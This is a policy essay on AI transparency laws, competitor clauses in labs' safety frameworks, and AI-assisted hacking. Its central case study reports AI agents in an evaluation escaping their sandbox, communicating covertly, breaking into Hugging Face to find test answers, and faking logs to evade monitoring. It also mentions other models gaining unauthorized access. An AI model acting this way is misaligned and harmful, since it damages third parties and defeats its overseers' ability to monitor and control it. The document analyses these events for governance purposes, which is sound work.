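There is already evidence that attackers use AI for hacking. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned on November 24 of "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

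The rise began shortly after Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, but the timing alone doesn't show that the model caused it. Open-weight models also can't account for all of the rise, given the resold access.

Attackers may use a model well behind the best because it is much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro doesn't get as far on each attempt, but that may not matter against an organization that hasn't installed last year's updates. Estimates of the lag track the best open-weight model, so they don't measure the harm from weaker ones that many people can afford to run.

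The agency's advice is sound for the attacks it described, but it would not have been enough against the method Epoch tested on Firefox. A user who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been exposed. Nothing in the agency's account suggests that criminals are using this method yet.

### The preparation window

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model without the same safeguards. Whether they finish in time depends on the lag, on how long the developer waits before telling anyone, and on how long the defenders need:

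time to spare = capability lag − delay before disclosure − time needed to respond.

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, staff at Alder, the invented large developer, find that their new closed model can break into software that most hospitals use. The software's suppliers and the hospitals need four months to write, test and install the fixes. An open-weight model matches the capability on September 1, six months later.

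| Case | Alder discloses | Hospitals finish | Open-weight model matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt disclosure, six-month lag | March 1 | July 1 | September 1 | Two months to spare |
| Disclosure three months late | June 1 | October 1 | September 1 | One month exposed |
| Prompt disclosure, three-month lag | March 1 | July 1 | June 1 | One month exposed |
| Late disclosure and a three-month lag | June 1 | October 1 | June 1 | Four months exposed |

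In this example, waiting three months to warn the suppliers does as much damage as halving the lag. Alder can't control how fast other companies catch up, but it can decide when to warn the suppliers. It might delay because it wants to use the model internally first or plans to say nothing until the product launch. Public estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, so defenders could have more time than those estimates suggest if a developer disclosed a dangerous capability while the model was still internal. This is one reason the timing of legal disclosure duties matters.

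Something close to the first case happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after they got access, and Fasano and colleagues treat that release as the end of the defenders' head start. Mythos Preview scores 165 on Epoch's index and GLM-5.3 scores 160, so defenders may have had somewhat longer before an open-weight model fully matched Mythos Preview. That extra time may have been short, because Moonshot's early benchmark results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in November, might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

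Even five months is a short time to fix 10,000 flaws, because defenders have to confirm each one, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads it as an admission that governments can no longer confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. Uren also says open-weight models have closed the gap with the frontier. The measurements don't go that far, but the advice to prepare now holds whether the gap is zero or five months.

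Each fix can also open its own, much shorter window for attack, as the Firefox experiment showed. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. If programmers publish a fix just after one update, users may wait seven days for the next, and an attacker who needs two days to turn the fix into an attack has five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them to users faster. A developer's early warning helps find the flaws, but it doesn't shorten the wait between a fix's publication and its delivery to users.

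Developing a new vaccine or treatment against a biological weapon could take years. If the capability spreads within a few months, that would be too little time even if the developer disclosed it promptly. Some measures are quicker, such as tighter checks by companies that make DNA to order, and an early warning would give those companies a reason to act. It would also reach other developers while they could still decide not to publish weights with the same capability.

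## Do uncovered competitors weaken what covered developers promise?

When an open-weight model with no working safeguards can do nearly what a company's closed model does, the company has an obvious argument for relaxing its own safeguards. They cost money and slow down releases, and the company may decide that they protect nobody if attackers can download the same help elsewhere.

This is marginal-risk reasoning, which judges a model by the risk it adds to a baseline instead of by its total risk. The baseline could be people working without AI, the models of 2023, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's latest one. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider the method generally sensible, partly because marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. They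 point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths.

The argument is most plausible for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, a second equally helpful model may add little. This assumes that the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely, because a terrorist can do more harm by combining models with different strengths. Cheap hosted access to open-weight models has since made switching easier.

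The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

### The companies' clauses

By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen companies and institutes with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models. The table compares four of them.

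| Framework | What triggers the clause | What the company may relax | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Another developer has a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Safeguards in that capability area, if overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise and OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer | The adjustment, and information supporting its claim to be more protective |
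| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No trigger needed; stricter commitments apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant competitors have strong safety measures | The fuller safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | If it relies on marginal risk while industry-wide risk is high: how it compares with competitors, how that affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get regulation |
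| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Recommended security levels | Nothing stated in the clause |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | The catastrophe could happen without this particular model | The model doesn't count as "critical" | Nothing stated in the clause |

Some of this wording may have changed. In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated the page where Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced its framework. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though it was still applying the Preparedness Framework on September 1.

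According to METR, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. But if Meta and a rival have equally dangerous models, each company can say that the catastrophe would be possible without its own model. Neither model would then count as critical, even though withholding both would prevent the harm. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who develops cancer after asbestos exposure at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. No single mine was necessary to cause the cancer, yet some courts would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues also say it is unclear how Meta applies its test.

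Anthropic has reversed its default. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps some protections whatever others do, including those against help with known biological and chemical weapons. But Anthropic now promises to delay a model that could automate AI research only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or "strong evidence" that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong safety case.

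The state laws don't require a framework from a laboratory like Elm, the invented investor-funded company, so Elm could leave both conditions unproven by staying silent. Anthropic's stricter commitments would then not apply, even if Elm's safeguards were excellent. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

Silence should have the opposite effect on OpenAI, which must confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker before relaxing its own. Confirming this is hard with a closed model and much easier with an open-weight one such as GLM-5.3. OpenAI's clause also refers to broad levels of capability, so a model months behind OpenAI's best could meet the first condition. OpenAI would still have to judge that relaxing its safeguards didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

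### Full compliance with weaker promises

California lets a large developer change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical large developer, promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a virus until outside testers have tried for 500 hours to break its safeguards and failed. An open-weight model with the same capability then appears. Alder cuts the requirement to 50 hours, publishes the change and its reason, runs the shorter test and releases its model. Its release report describes the test truthfully.

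Alder has obeyed the law, and an auditor who compared its conduct with its framework would find no violation. Alder would have broken its framework only if it had released the model before changing the rule. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't prevent Alder from changing the rule first and then releasing the model, because Alder can count the whole risk and still decide to accept it.

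The clauses on competitors are even further from the law's reach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to comply with SB 53, has no such clause. OpenAI's is in its separate, voluntary Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. A company could therefore relax its voluntary policy without amending the document California enforces, provided that document was general enough to fit both versions. In its compliance document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which leaves much to its judgment.

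The EU AI Act leaves less room for this because it requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. But Williams and colleagues think the Code of Practice lets companies compare their security with that of open models, and they find it unclear whether companies can do the same for other safeguards.

### Five small increases

Williams and colleagues describe two ways competitor baselines could erode standards. In a race to the bottom, one careless company sets the standard and others quickly follow. In the second, slower case, which they compare to a frog in gradually heated water, each company adds a little risk and nobody notices the total.

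Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Five companies each release a model in turn, and each considers a 10% increase over the current risk acceptable.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00% | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 1.10% | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 1.21% | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
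| Fourth | 1.33% | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 1.46% | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |

After n releases the risk is 1% × 1.1^n, so eight releases would more than double it. The permitted increase also grows with each release. The first company can add 0.10 percentage points, and the fifth can add about 0.15 under the same test.

The public could see the pattern if every company published its estimate. But if the second and fourth companies don't have to publish theirs, the public sees only three increases of 10%, which combine to 33%, about half the true figure.

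The percentages are invented, and no company can measure such risks this precisely. The example also assumes that every release adds risk. If the later models were perfect substitutes for the first, they would add no misuse risk. In practice, a new model usually has new abilities or reaches new users, and the risk of losing control grows with each additional model even if the models are identical. With five models that each had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escape would be 4.9%.

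A fixed baseline would stop the drift. If no release could take the risk more than 25% above its original level, the third company would have to add safeguards or wait. Companies already use fixed baselines for some capability tests. OpenAI measures how much its models help with biological weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's test for novel weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. But a fixed limit on total risk may be unfair, since it would stop the third company for adding about as much risk as the first. Somebody would have to divide the allowance among the companies, and none of them can do that alone.

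### Holding back alone

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI similarly wrote in September 2026 that technical work inside individual laboratories "will not be enough" without shared standards for slowing or stopping.

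This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional promise to pause, because a long pause by one laboratory could hand its lead to another. But every company can think of itself as the responsible one, so the argument could justify continuing under almost any circumstances. It is also a weaker argument against filters and access controls, which a company can often keep without giving up its lead.

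Marginal-risk reasoning can also leave out the value of the months before an equally capable open-weight model appears. Safeguards on a closed model still give defenders time to prepare during those months, so the expectation that a competitor will catch up later is a poor reason to relax them now.

A company will sometimes hold back alone, as OpenAI did in August 2026. After finding that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, said its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

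OpenAI was also under scrutiny after another of its models broke into Hugging Face, so caution may not have been its only motive. The episode isn't a full test of the competitor clause, because open-weight models were still well behind the best closed ones in hacking, but it is evidence against the idea that competition always makes companies hurry.

### Avoiding the duties altogether

A company could try to avoid having to make promises instead of weakening them. It might split itself up, train models just below the threshold, or publish its weights. Claims about how likely each of these is are still mostly predictions.

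A company couldn't avoid the revenue test by splitting into subsidiaries, but it might avoid the compute test, because SB 53 has no rule for adding affiliates' compute together. If one subsidiary trained a model to just below the threshold and another took it over, both might fall outside the definition of a frontier developer, though a court could well treat the two as one.

A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stay just below the threshold by giving up only about a tenth of its compute, while Alder, at 4 × 10^26, would have to give up three-quarters. GPT-5 probably fell below the threshold, but it isn't a documented case of avoidance, because OpenAI released it before SB 53 took effect.

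Developers would avoid very few obligations by publishing their models' weights, since neither the state laws nor Europe's upper tier exempts open models. The reported exemption from federal testing would have given them more reason to publish, though that testing is voluntary.

A large company has little reason to restructure to avoid these duties while they are so light. The incentive would grow if legislators added mandatory testing or larger fines. There is clearer evidence of lobbying than of restructuring, since opponents' concerns helped raise SB 53's revenue threshold.

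### Does disclosure expose weaker promises?

Supporters of disclosure can reply that companies will hesitate to make bad changes they must publish, because regulators, journalists and rivals will see them. Anthropic's February 24, 2026, rewrite of its policy is a good test of this claim.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A later version dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

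Outsiders noticed the change almost immediately, and Anthropic gave its reasons. In response to readers' comments, it clarified two passages in April, one defining its threshold for automated AI research and the other confirming that it could still pause if it chose. But Version 3.4 still lacks the promise. Even if the promise had been in Anthropic's legally required framework, SB 53 wouldn't have given California any power to object to its removal.

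The rewrite removed a firm promise but added some disclosure about how Anthropic makes its decisions. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

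The episode is good evidence that competition can weaken promises, but weaker evidence about uncovered competitors in particular. OpenAI and Google, which the state laws cover, were among Anthropic's main rivals. Anthropic also changed the policy in anticipation of a situation it feared but said had "not yet arisen," in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards.

Changes to developers' promises don't always go in the same direction. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. In the newer text, it still says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

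Smaller changes are harder to judge than Anthropic's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. SB 53 should help with the frameworks it covers, because it requires developers to give reasons. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a stated limit, outsiders can see that the wording has changed but not how much more risk the company will accept. They would learn even less from Elm, which could drop a similar promise it had never published.

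## How much of transparency's value survives when capability is widely held?

Supporters of transparency laws can accept that some developers will disclose nothing and still say that the laws help in every scenario. Their claim depends on four premises.

1. Disclosure reveals the danger.
2. Somebody who learns of the danger can act in time.
3. The dangerous models belong to developers that disclose.
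4. Disclosure does little harm if legislators prepared for the wrong threat.

All four premises are easiest to defend under concentrated development, when a few companies have the dangerous capability and the laws cover all of them. Under multipolar development, when many independent developers in several countries have it, the third premise is clearly harder to defend. The other three also change, though not always for the worse.

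### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on the first two premises comes from an incident in which the third was true. The models involved belonged to OpenAI, one of the companies legislators had in mind when they wrote these laws.

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it tested one of them without the safeguards it uses on public products. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Copies of the model, called agents, each worked on a task alone and were supposed to have no access to the internet or one another. They found flaws in the software that fetched code packages for them, and used that software to reach the internet and exchange messages. Then they broke into Hugging Face because they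 thought it might store the answers. Most agents already had the right answers but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found those answers.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and its repairs clear the message board |
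| July 8 | Agents rebuild the message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system broke in |
| July 19–20 | An OpenAI alert prompts an investigation, which links the agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside groups publish full reports |

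The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out three days before OpenAI's own alert. Once OpenAI's security staff understood what had happened, the company told the public within about a day. It said it was sharing early findings to help defenders (OpenAI, 2026).

The officials who administer California's law say it required none of this. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic damage, and the hack caused none of these.

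The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, is less clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior," meaning deception, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. Outside investigators found that agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at getting around monitoring. The state would still have had to find that this behavior demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk and that the model was above the compute threshold, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it was. The officials' reading is defensible, but the text didn't require it.

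SB 53's other requirements didn't make the danger public either. OpenAI didn't have to publish a release report for a model it never released, and its summaries of internal risk are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether those summaries mentioned the signs from May. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

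The EU AI Act probably did require OpenAI to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable and note that OpenAI told the AI Office about it, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test. The Act also doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident, nicknamed RubyGems. The deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting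 under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI's public statement came well within that time, if the five days began when its staff made the connection.

The late start of the reporting period was a bigger problem than the deadline. If California had required a report within 15 days of any escape from a test environment, counting from late May, OpenAI would have owed one by mid-June, about four weeks before its agents got into Hugging Face. The federal FRONTIER Act's definition, which includes any loss of control of a frontier model, might have had that effect. It might also have failed, because a company can report only what its staff recognize and pass on, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board.

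Facts about OpenAI's ordinary practice would have been more useful and could have been available earlier. OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents by having software read their written reasoning, but it didn't run those monitors on these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. SB 53 lets companies decide whether their frontier frameworks list which internal tests run without monitoring. If the law had required that list, an outsider could have asked about this gap months before the attack.

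OpenAI also chose to limit what it did disclose. The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, examined 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called it an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it." Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to a May hijacking of a German website that the company hadn't disclosed.

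The first premise therefore held late and mostly by choice. The second held up better. OpenAI paused some training and now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Some of that would have happened without publicity, since the company was badly frightened. Outsiders also acted. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient and demanded more, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarizes. Anthropic was included because one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI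 over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### The premises when many developers have the capability

OpenAI wrote in August that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities." The next agents to carry out an attack like this one could belong to a developer with no duty to report them and no security team to notice. But somebody with a downloaded model and a small budget couldn't easily repeat this attack, because it took so much computing. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, and those that drove it used extraordinary amounts of reasoning.

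When many developers have similar models, a single report can reveal more about capability than it used to. If Alder, the invented large developer, finds that its model can break into hospital software, hospitals learn something about every model of that strength, whoever built it. Reports about a developer's controls don't carry over in this way. Even a thorough account of OpenAI's test machines can't show whether Elm, the invented investor-funded laboratory, monitors its own. So the first premise still holds fairly well for what models can do, but poorly for how safely people are handling them.

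The number of developers also affects who can act on what they disclose. When there are only a few, officials can press each one and customers can threaten to leave. Bommasani and colleagues expected incident reports to help existing agencies use powers they already had, and Bonta's suit shows that a state can take a well-known local company to court. When there are dozens of developers, persuading Alder to hold a model back doesn't keep the capability unavailable for long. The people who can still act are those who would be attacked or who supply what an attacker needs.

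SB 53 is poorly designed for warning other developers, software suppliers or companies in danger. Officials may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute doesn't mention these other groups as recipients. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) draws the same general lesson from the Hugging Face case and argues for better rules on sharing information.

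Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, supports the third premise. "I think the genie is out of the bottle, so to speak," he told Mission Local, pointing to the countless open models that anyone can download and alter, many of them made abroad. SB 53 doesn't cover most of those models.

The fourth premise also gets weaker. A published description of a hacking method does little harm if only three companies have models good enough to use it, but it can do much more if anyone can download such a model. People who read the reports will also get a roughly complete picture when the laws cover every important developer, but under multipolar development they may wrongly think the picture is complete.

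### Which duties keep their value

The duties don't all lose value at the same rate, and the order depends on the threat.

| Threat | Duty that keeps most value as capability spreads | Duty that loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Incident reports, if other laboratories can read them | Confidential internal-use summaries |
| Misuse by outsiders | Results of capability tests | Descriptions of safeguards |
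| Competition among developers | Published changes to frameworks | Promises about what the company will do |
| Seizure of power by a few | Whistleblower protection | Release reports |

**Loss of control.** Disclosure can still make covered laboratories safer, but each new uncovered laboratory adds a place where a model could escape unseen. Incident reports help uncovered laboratories only if they contain lessons that apply elsewhere. OpenAI's report found that running the research model with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the hacking test. Any laboratory can use that result, including one that doesn't have to report incidents itself. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, though it is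 unclear whether OpenAI's example prompted them. If OpenAI had only reported confidentially to a state office, other laboratories would have learned from the incident only if officials passed the lesson on.

An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so once there are alternatives to Alder's models, a description of Alder's filters is less useful for judging the overall danger from misuse. Alder's test results become a forecast of what other models will be able to do. If its best model can help a novice with one difficult step in making a virus, a biosecurity official should expect downloadable models to do the same before long.

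Disclosure may lose value fastest as a way to reassure competitors, because two rivals are reassured only if each can see what the other is doing. Suppose four of five leading developers publish their safety practices. Both sides then disclose in six of the ten possible pairs of developers. If five more developers catch up and none of them discloses, both sides disclose in only six of 45 pairs. The share of pairs with mutual disclosure falls from 60% to 13%, while the share of developers that disclose falls only from 80% to 40%. Disclosure can also make a race worse if a company learns that its rival is ahead. Published changes to frameworks keep some value because they at least show when competition is eroding standards among the covered firms.

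When capability is widely held, seizing power is harder because plotters can't count on being the only ones with a powerful system. Disclosure loses value here partly because there is less danger to reveal. The remaining danger is that a group gains a lead in secret, and that group would owe no release report because it wouldn't release its best model. An employee might be the only source of information about the plan, but SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover Cedar, the invented company below the compute threshold. Even at Elm, where the protection does apply, an employee would have to show that the plan fell within a definition of catastrophic risk that wasn't written for coups.

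### Direct value and warning value

Disclosure can reduce risk in two ways. Its direct value comes from changing what a covered developer does, for example when publicity leads OpenAI to monitor its internal tests. Its warning value comes from telling other people what they will soon face from developers the law doesn't cover. For a single threat, the two add up to

value = c × d + (1 − c) × w.

Here c is the share of the risk that arises at covered developers, d is the proportion by which disclosure cuts that risk, and w is the proportion by which warnings cut the rest. The result is the fraction of total risk that disclosure removes.

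Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following inputs are invented. Let disclosure cut risk at covered developers by a fifth (d = 0.20), and risk elsewhere by a twentieth (w = 0.05). When covered developers account for 90% of the risk, the value is

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.185.

When they account for only 40%, it is

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.110,

which is about 41% lower. The table repeats the calculation for other values of w.

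| Cut in risk elsewhere (w) | Value when c = 0.9 | Value when c = 0.4 | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (disclosure helps attackers more than defenders) | 0.175 | 0.050 | 71% |
| 0 | 0.180 | 0.080 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.110 | 41% |
| 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.170 | 13% |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0% |

Lowering c by 0.5 always reduces transparency's value by 0.5 × (d − w). If warnings reduced uncovered developers' risk as effectively as direct pressure reduces covered developers' risk, w would equal d, and transparency would be worth the same whoever held the dangerous models. The robustness claim therefore depends mostly on w, although its supporters usually argue that d is high.

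For w to be large, the warning has to leave time for a response before the capability spreads, be specific enough to act on, and reach people who can use it. Warnings about hacking often meet these conditions. When OpenAI told its package software supplier about the flaws OpenAI's agents had used, the supplier could write a fix that protected its other customers from any model that tried to exploit them. For biological weapons, w is probably much smaller, since some defences take years. It is close to zero when a company the laws don't cover is secretly planning to seize power, because another company's report wouldn't reveal the plan.

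California's confidential reports and long delays keep w lower than it could be, and raising w may be easier than extending the law. If c = 0.4 and w = 0.05, a new statute that raised c to 0.6 would increase the value from 0.110 to 0.140. Doubling w to 0.10 without changing coverage would produce the same increase. The estimate for the new statute assumes that newly covered developers would respond as well as those already covered, which is optimistic if many of the new ones are abroad.

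The formula gives the share of risk that disclosure removes but leaves out the total risk, which may grow as more developers acquire dangerous capabilities. With w = 0.05, the share falls from 0.185 to 0.110, but if the spread of these capabilities raised the total by more than 68%, disclosure would still prevent more harm than before. The fall in share is therefore no reason by itself to repeal a law.

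It also treats d as fixed. Competitor clauses let a covered company relax its safeguards because an uncovered one has caught up, so a lower c can also reduce d. If d fell from 0.20 to 0.15 at the same time, the value would be 0.090 instead of 0.110. And c is hard to determine. If somebody misuses a modified copy of a model that Alder published, the harm arises partly at a covered developer and partly outside. c also depends on which law applies, since Cedar's share of the risk counts as covered in Europe but not in California.

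### Three objections

The most familiar objection to partial coverage is Newsom's warning, in his SB 1047 veto, about a false sense of security. The Hugging Face case shows that people can be falsely reassured about covered developers too. If officials stand by their reading of the law, the state's first yearly summary of critical safety incidents will leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026, and legislators could easily take a low number for good news.

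This objection is a good reason to change how officials present the information. The yearly summary could say which developers and incidents the law doesn't reach, and list important incidents that became public by other routes. Having no law wouldn't give people a more accurate picture. KQED points out that a company's silence about containment failures doesn't mean it has had none, and that was just as true before SB 53. The objection is stronger when a hospital or an insurer treats a missing report as a sign of safety, because they may never see the state's caveats.

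A second objection is that disclosure burdens the more careful firms. The paperwork is a small burden for a company that can train a frontier model, but the legal exposure is more serious. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model it rated a high cybersecurity risk without the specific safeguards that OpenAI's published framework promised for such models (Fortune, 2026). Whether or not the accusation was right, the group could make it only because OpenAI had made a specific promise. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse, and one with no framework couldn't have been accused of breaking it.

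The objection is strongest where companies disclose more than the law requires. OpenAI's candid report exposed it to criticism that a rival could have avoided by keeping a similar escape secret. A legislature could set minimum contents for frameworks, so that companies gained nothing by being vague, and give some legal protection to companies that promptly report near misses. The protection would have to exclude the carelessness behind an incident, or companies would use quick reports to avoid liability for it. OpenAI doesn't seem to find the present burden too heavy, since it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the break-in. But a company of its size can afford tougher rules more easily than its smaller competitors can.

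The third objection, that disclosure spreads dangerous knowledge, becomes more serious as capability spreads. With w at −0.05 in the formula, meaning published details help attackers more than defenders, disclosure loses 71% of its value as c falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Details could help attackers more if a developer described an attack method before anyone had fixed the flaw. A slower laboratory may also learn what to try next just from hearing that a capability exists.

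SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These exceptions help prevent harmful disclosures, but they also make it easy for companies to withhold too much. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) finds similar exceptions in a federal proposal from OpenAI "broad enough to absorb almost anything." Khan argues that a yearly audit wouldn't solve this, because the auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, not whether its report was complete. Khan proposes that companies confidentially file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions.

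That arrangement fits multipolar development well. The public needs to know roughly what a new model can do and when others may match it. Only suppliers, defenders and officials need the details of how the model does it. OpenAI did something like this when it told the makers of the package software about the flaws, though its public account still describes the general routes its agents took.

### Defences that work whoever built the model

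Some protective measures don't depend on knowing who trained a model or whether any law covers the developer. Hugging Face, for example, detected the intrusion and began to contain it before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's, and the same defences would have worked against agents running on a downloaded model. The defences were imperfect, since by then the agents had gained full control of at least one server and taken some private data.

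Stronger cyber defence mostly means familiar measures such as installing fixes quickly, limiting what each password or program can reach, and watching for unusual activity. These reduce the risk from both covered and uncovered developers. If they cut total hacking risk by a tenth, they are worth 0.10 in the formula whatever c is, which is almost as much as disclosure is worth at c = 0.4 in the first example.

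For biology, the closest equivalent is screening DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is and why they want it. An attacker who got instructions from an unknown model would still have to get past these checks. Screening fails if the attacker finds a company that doesn't screen, or if the attacker doesn't need to order DNA at all. A capable model might also help someone disguise a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles the known ones.

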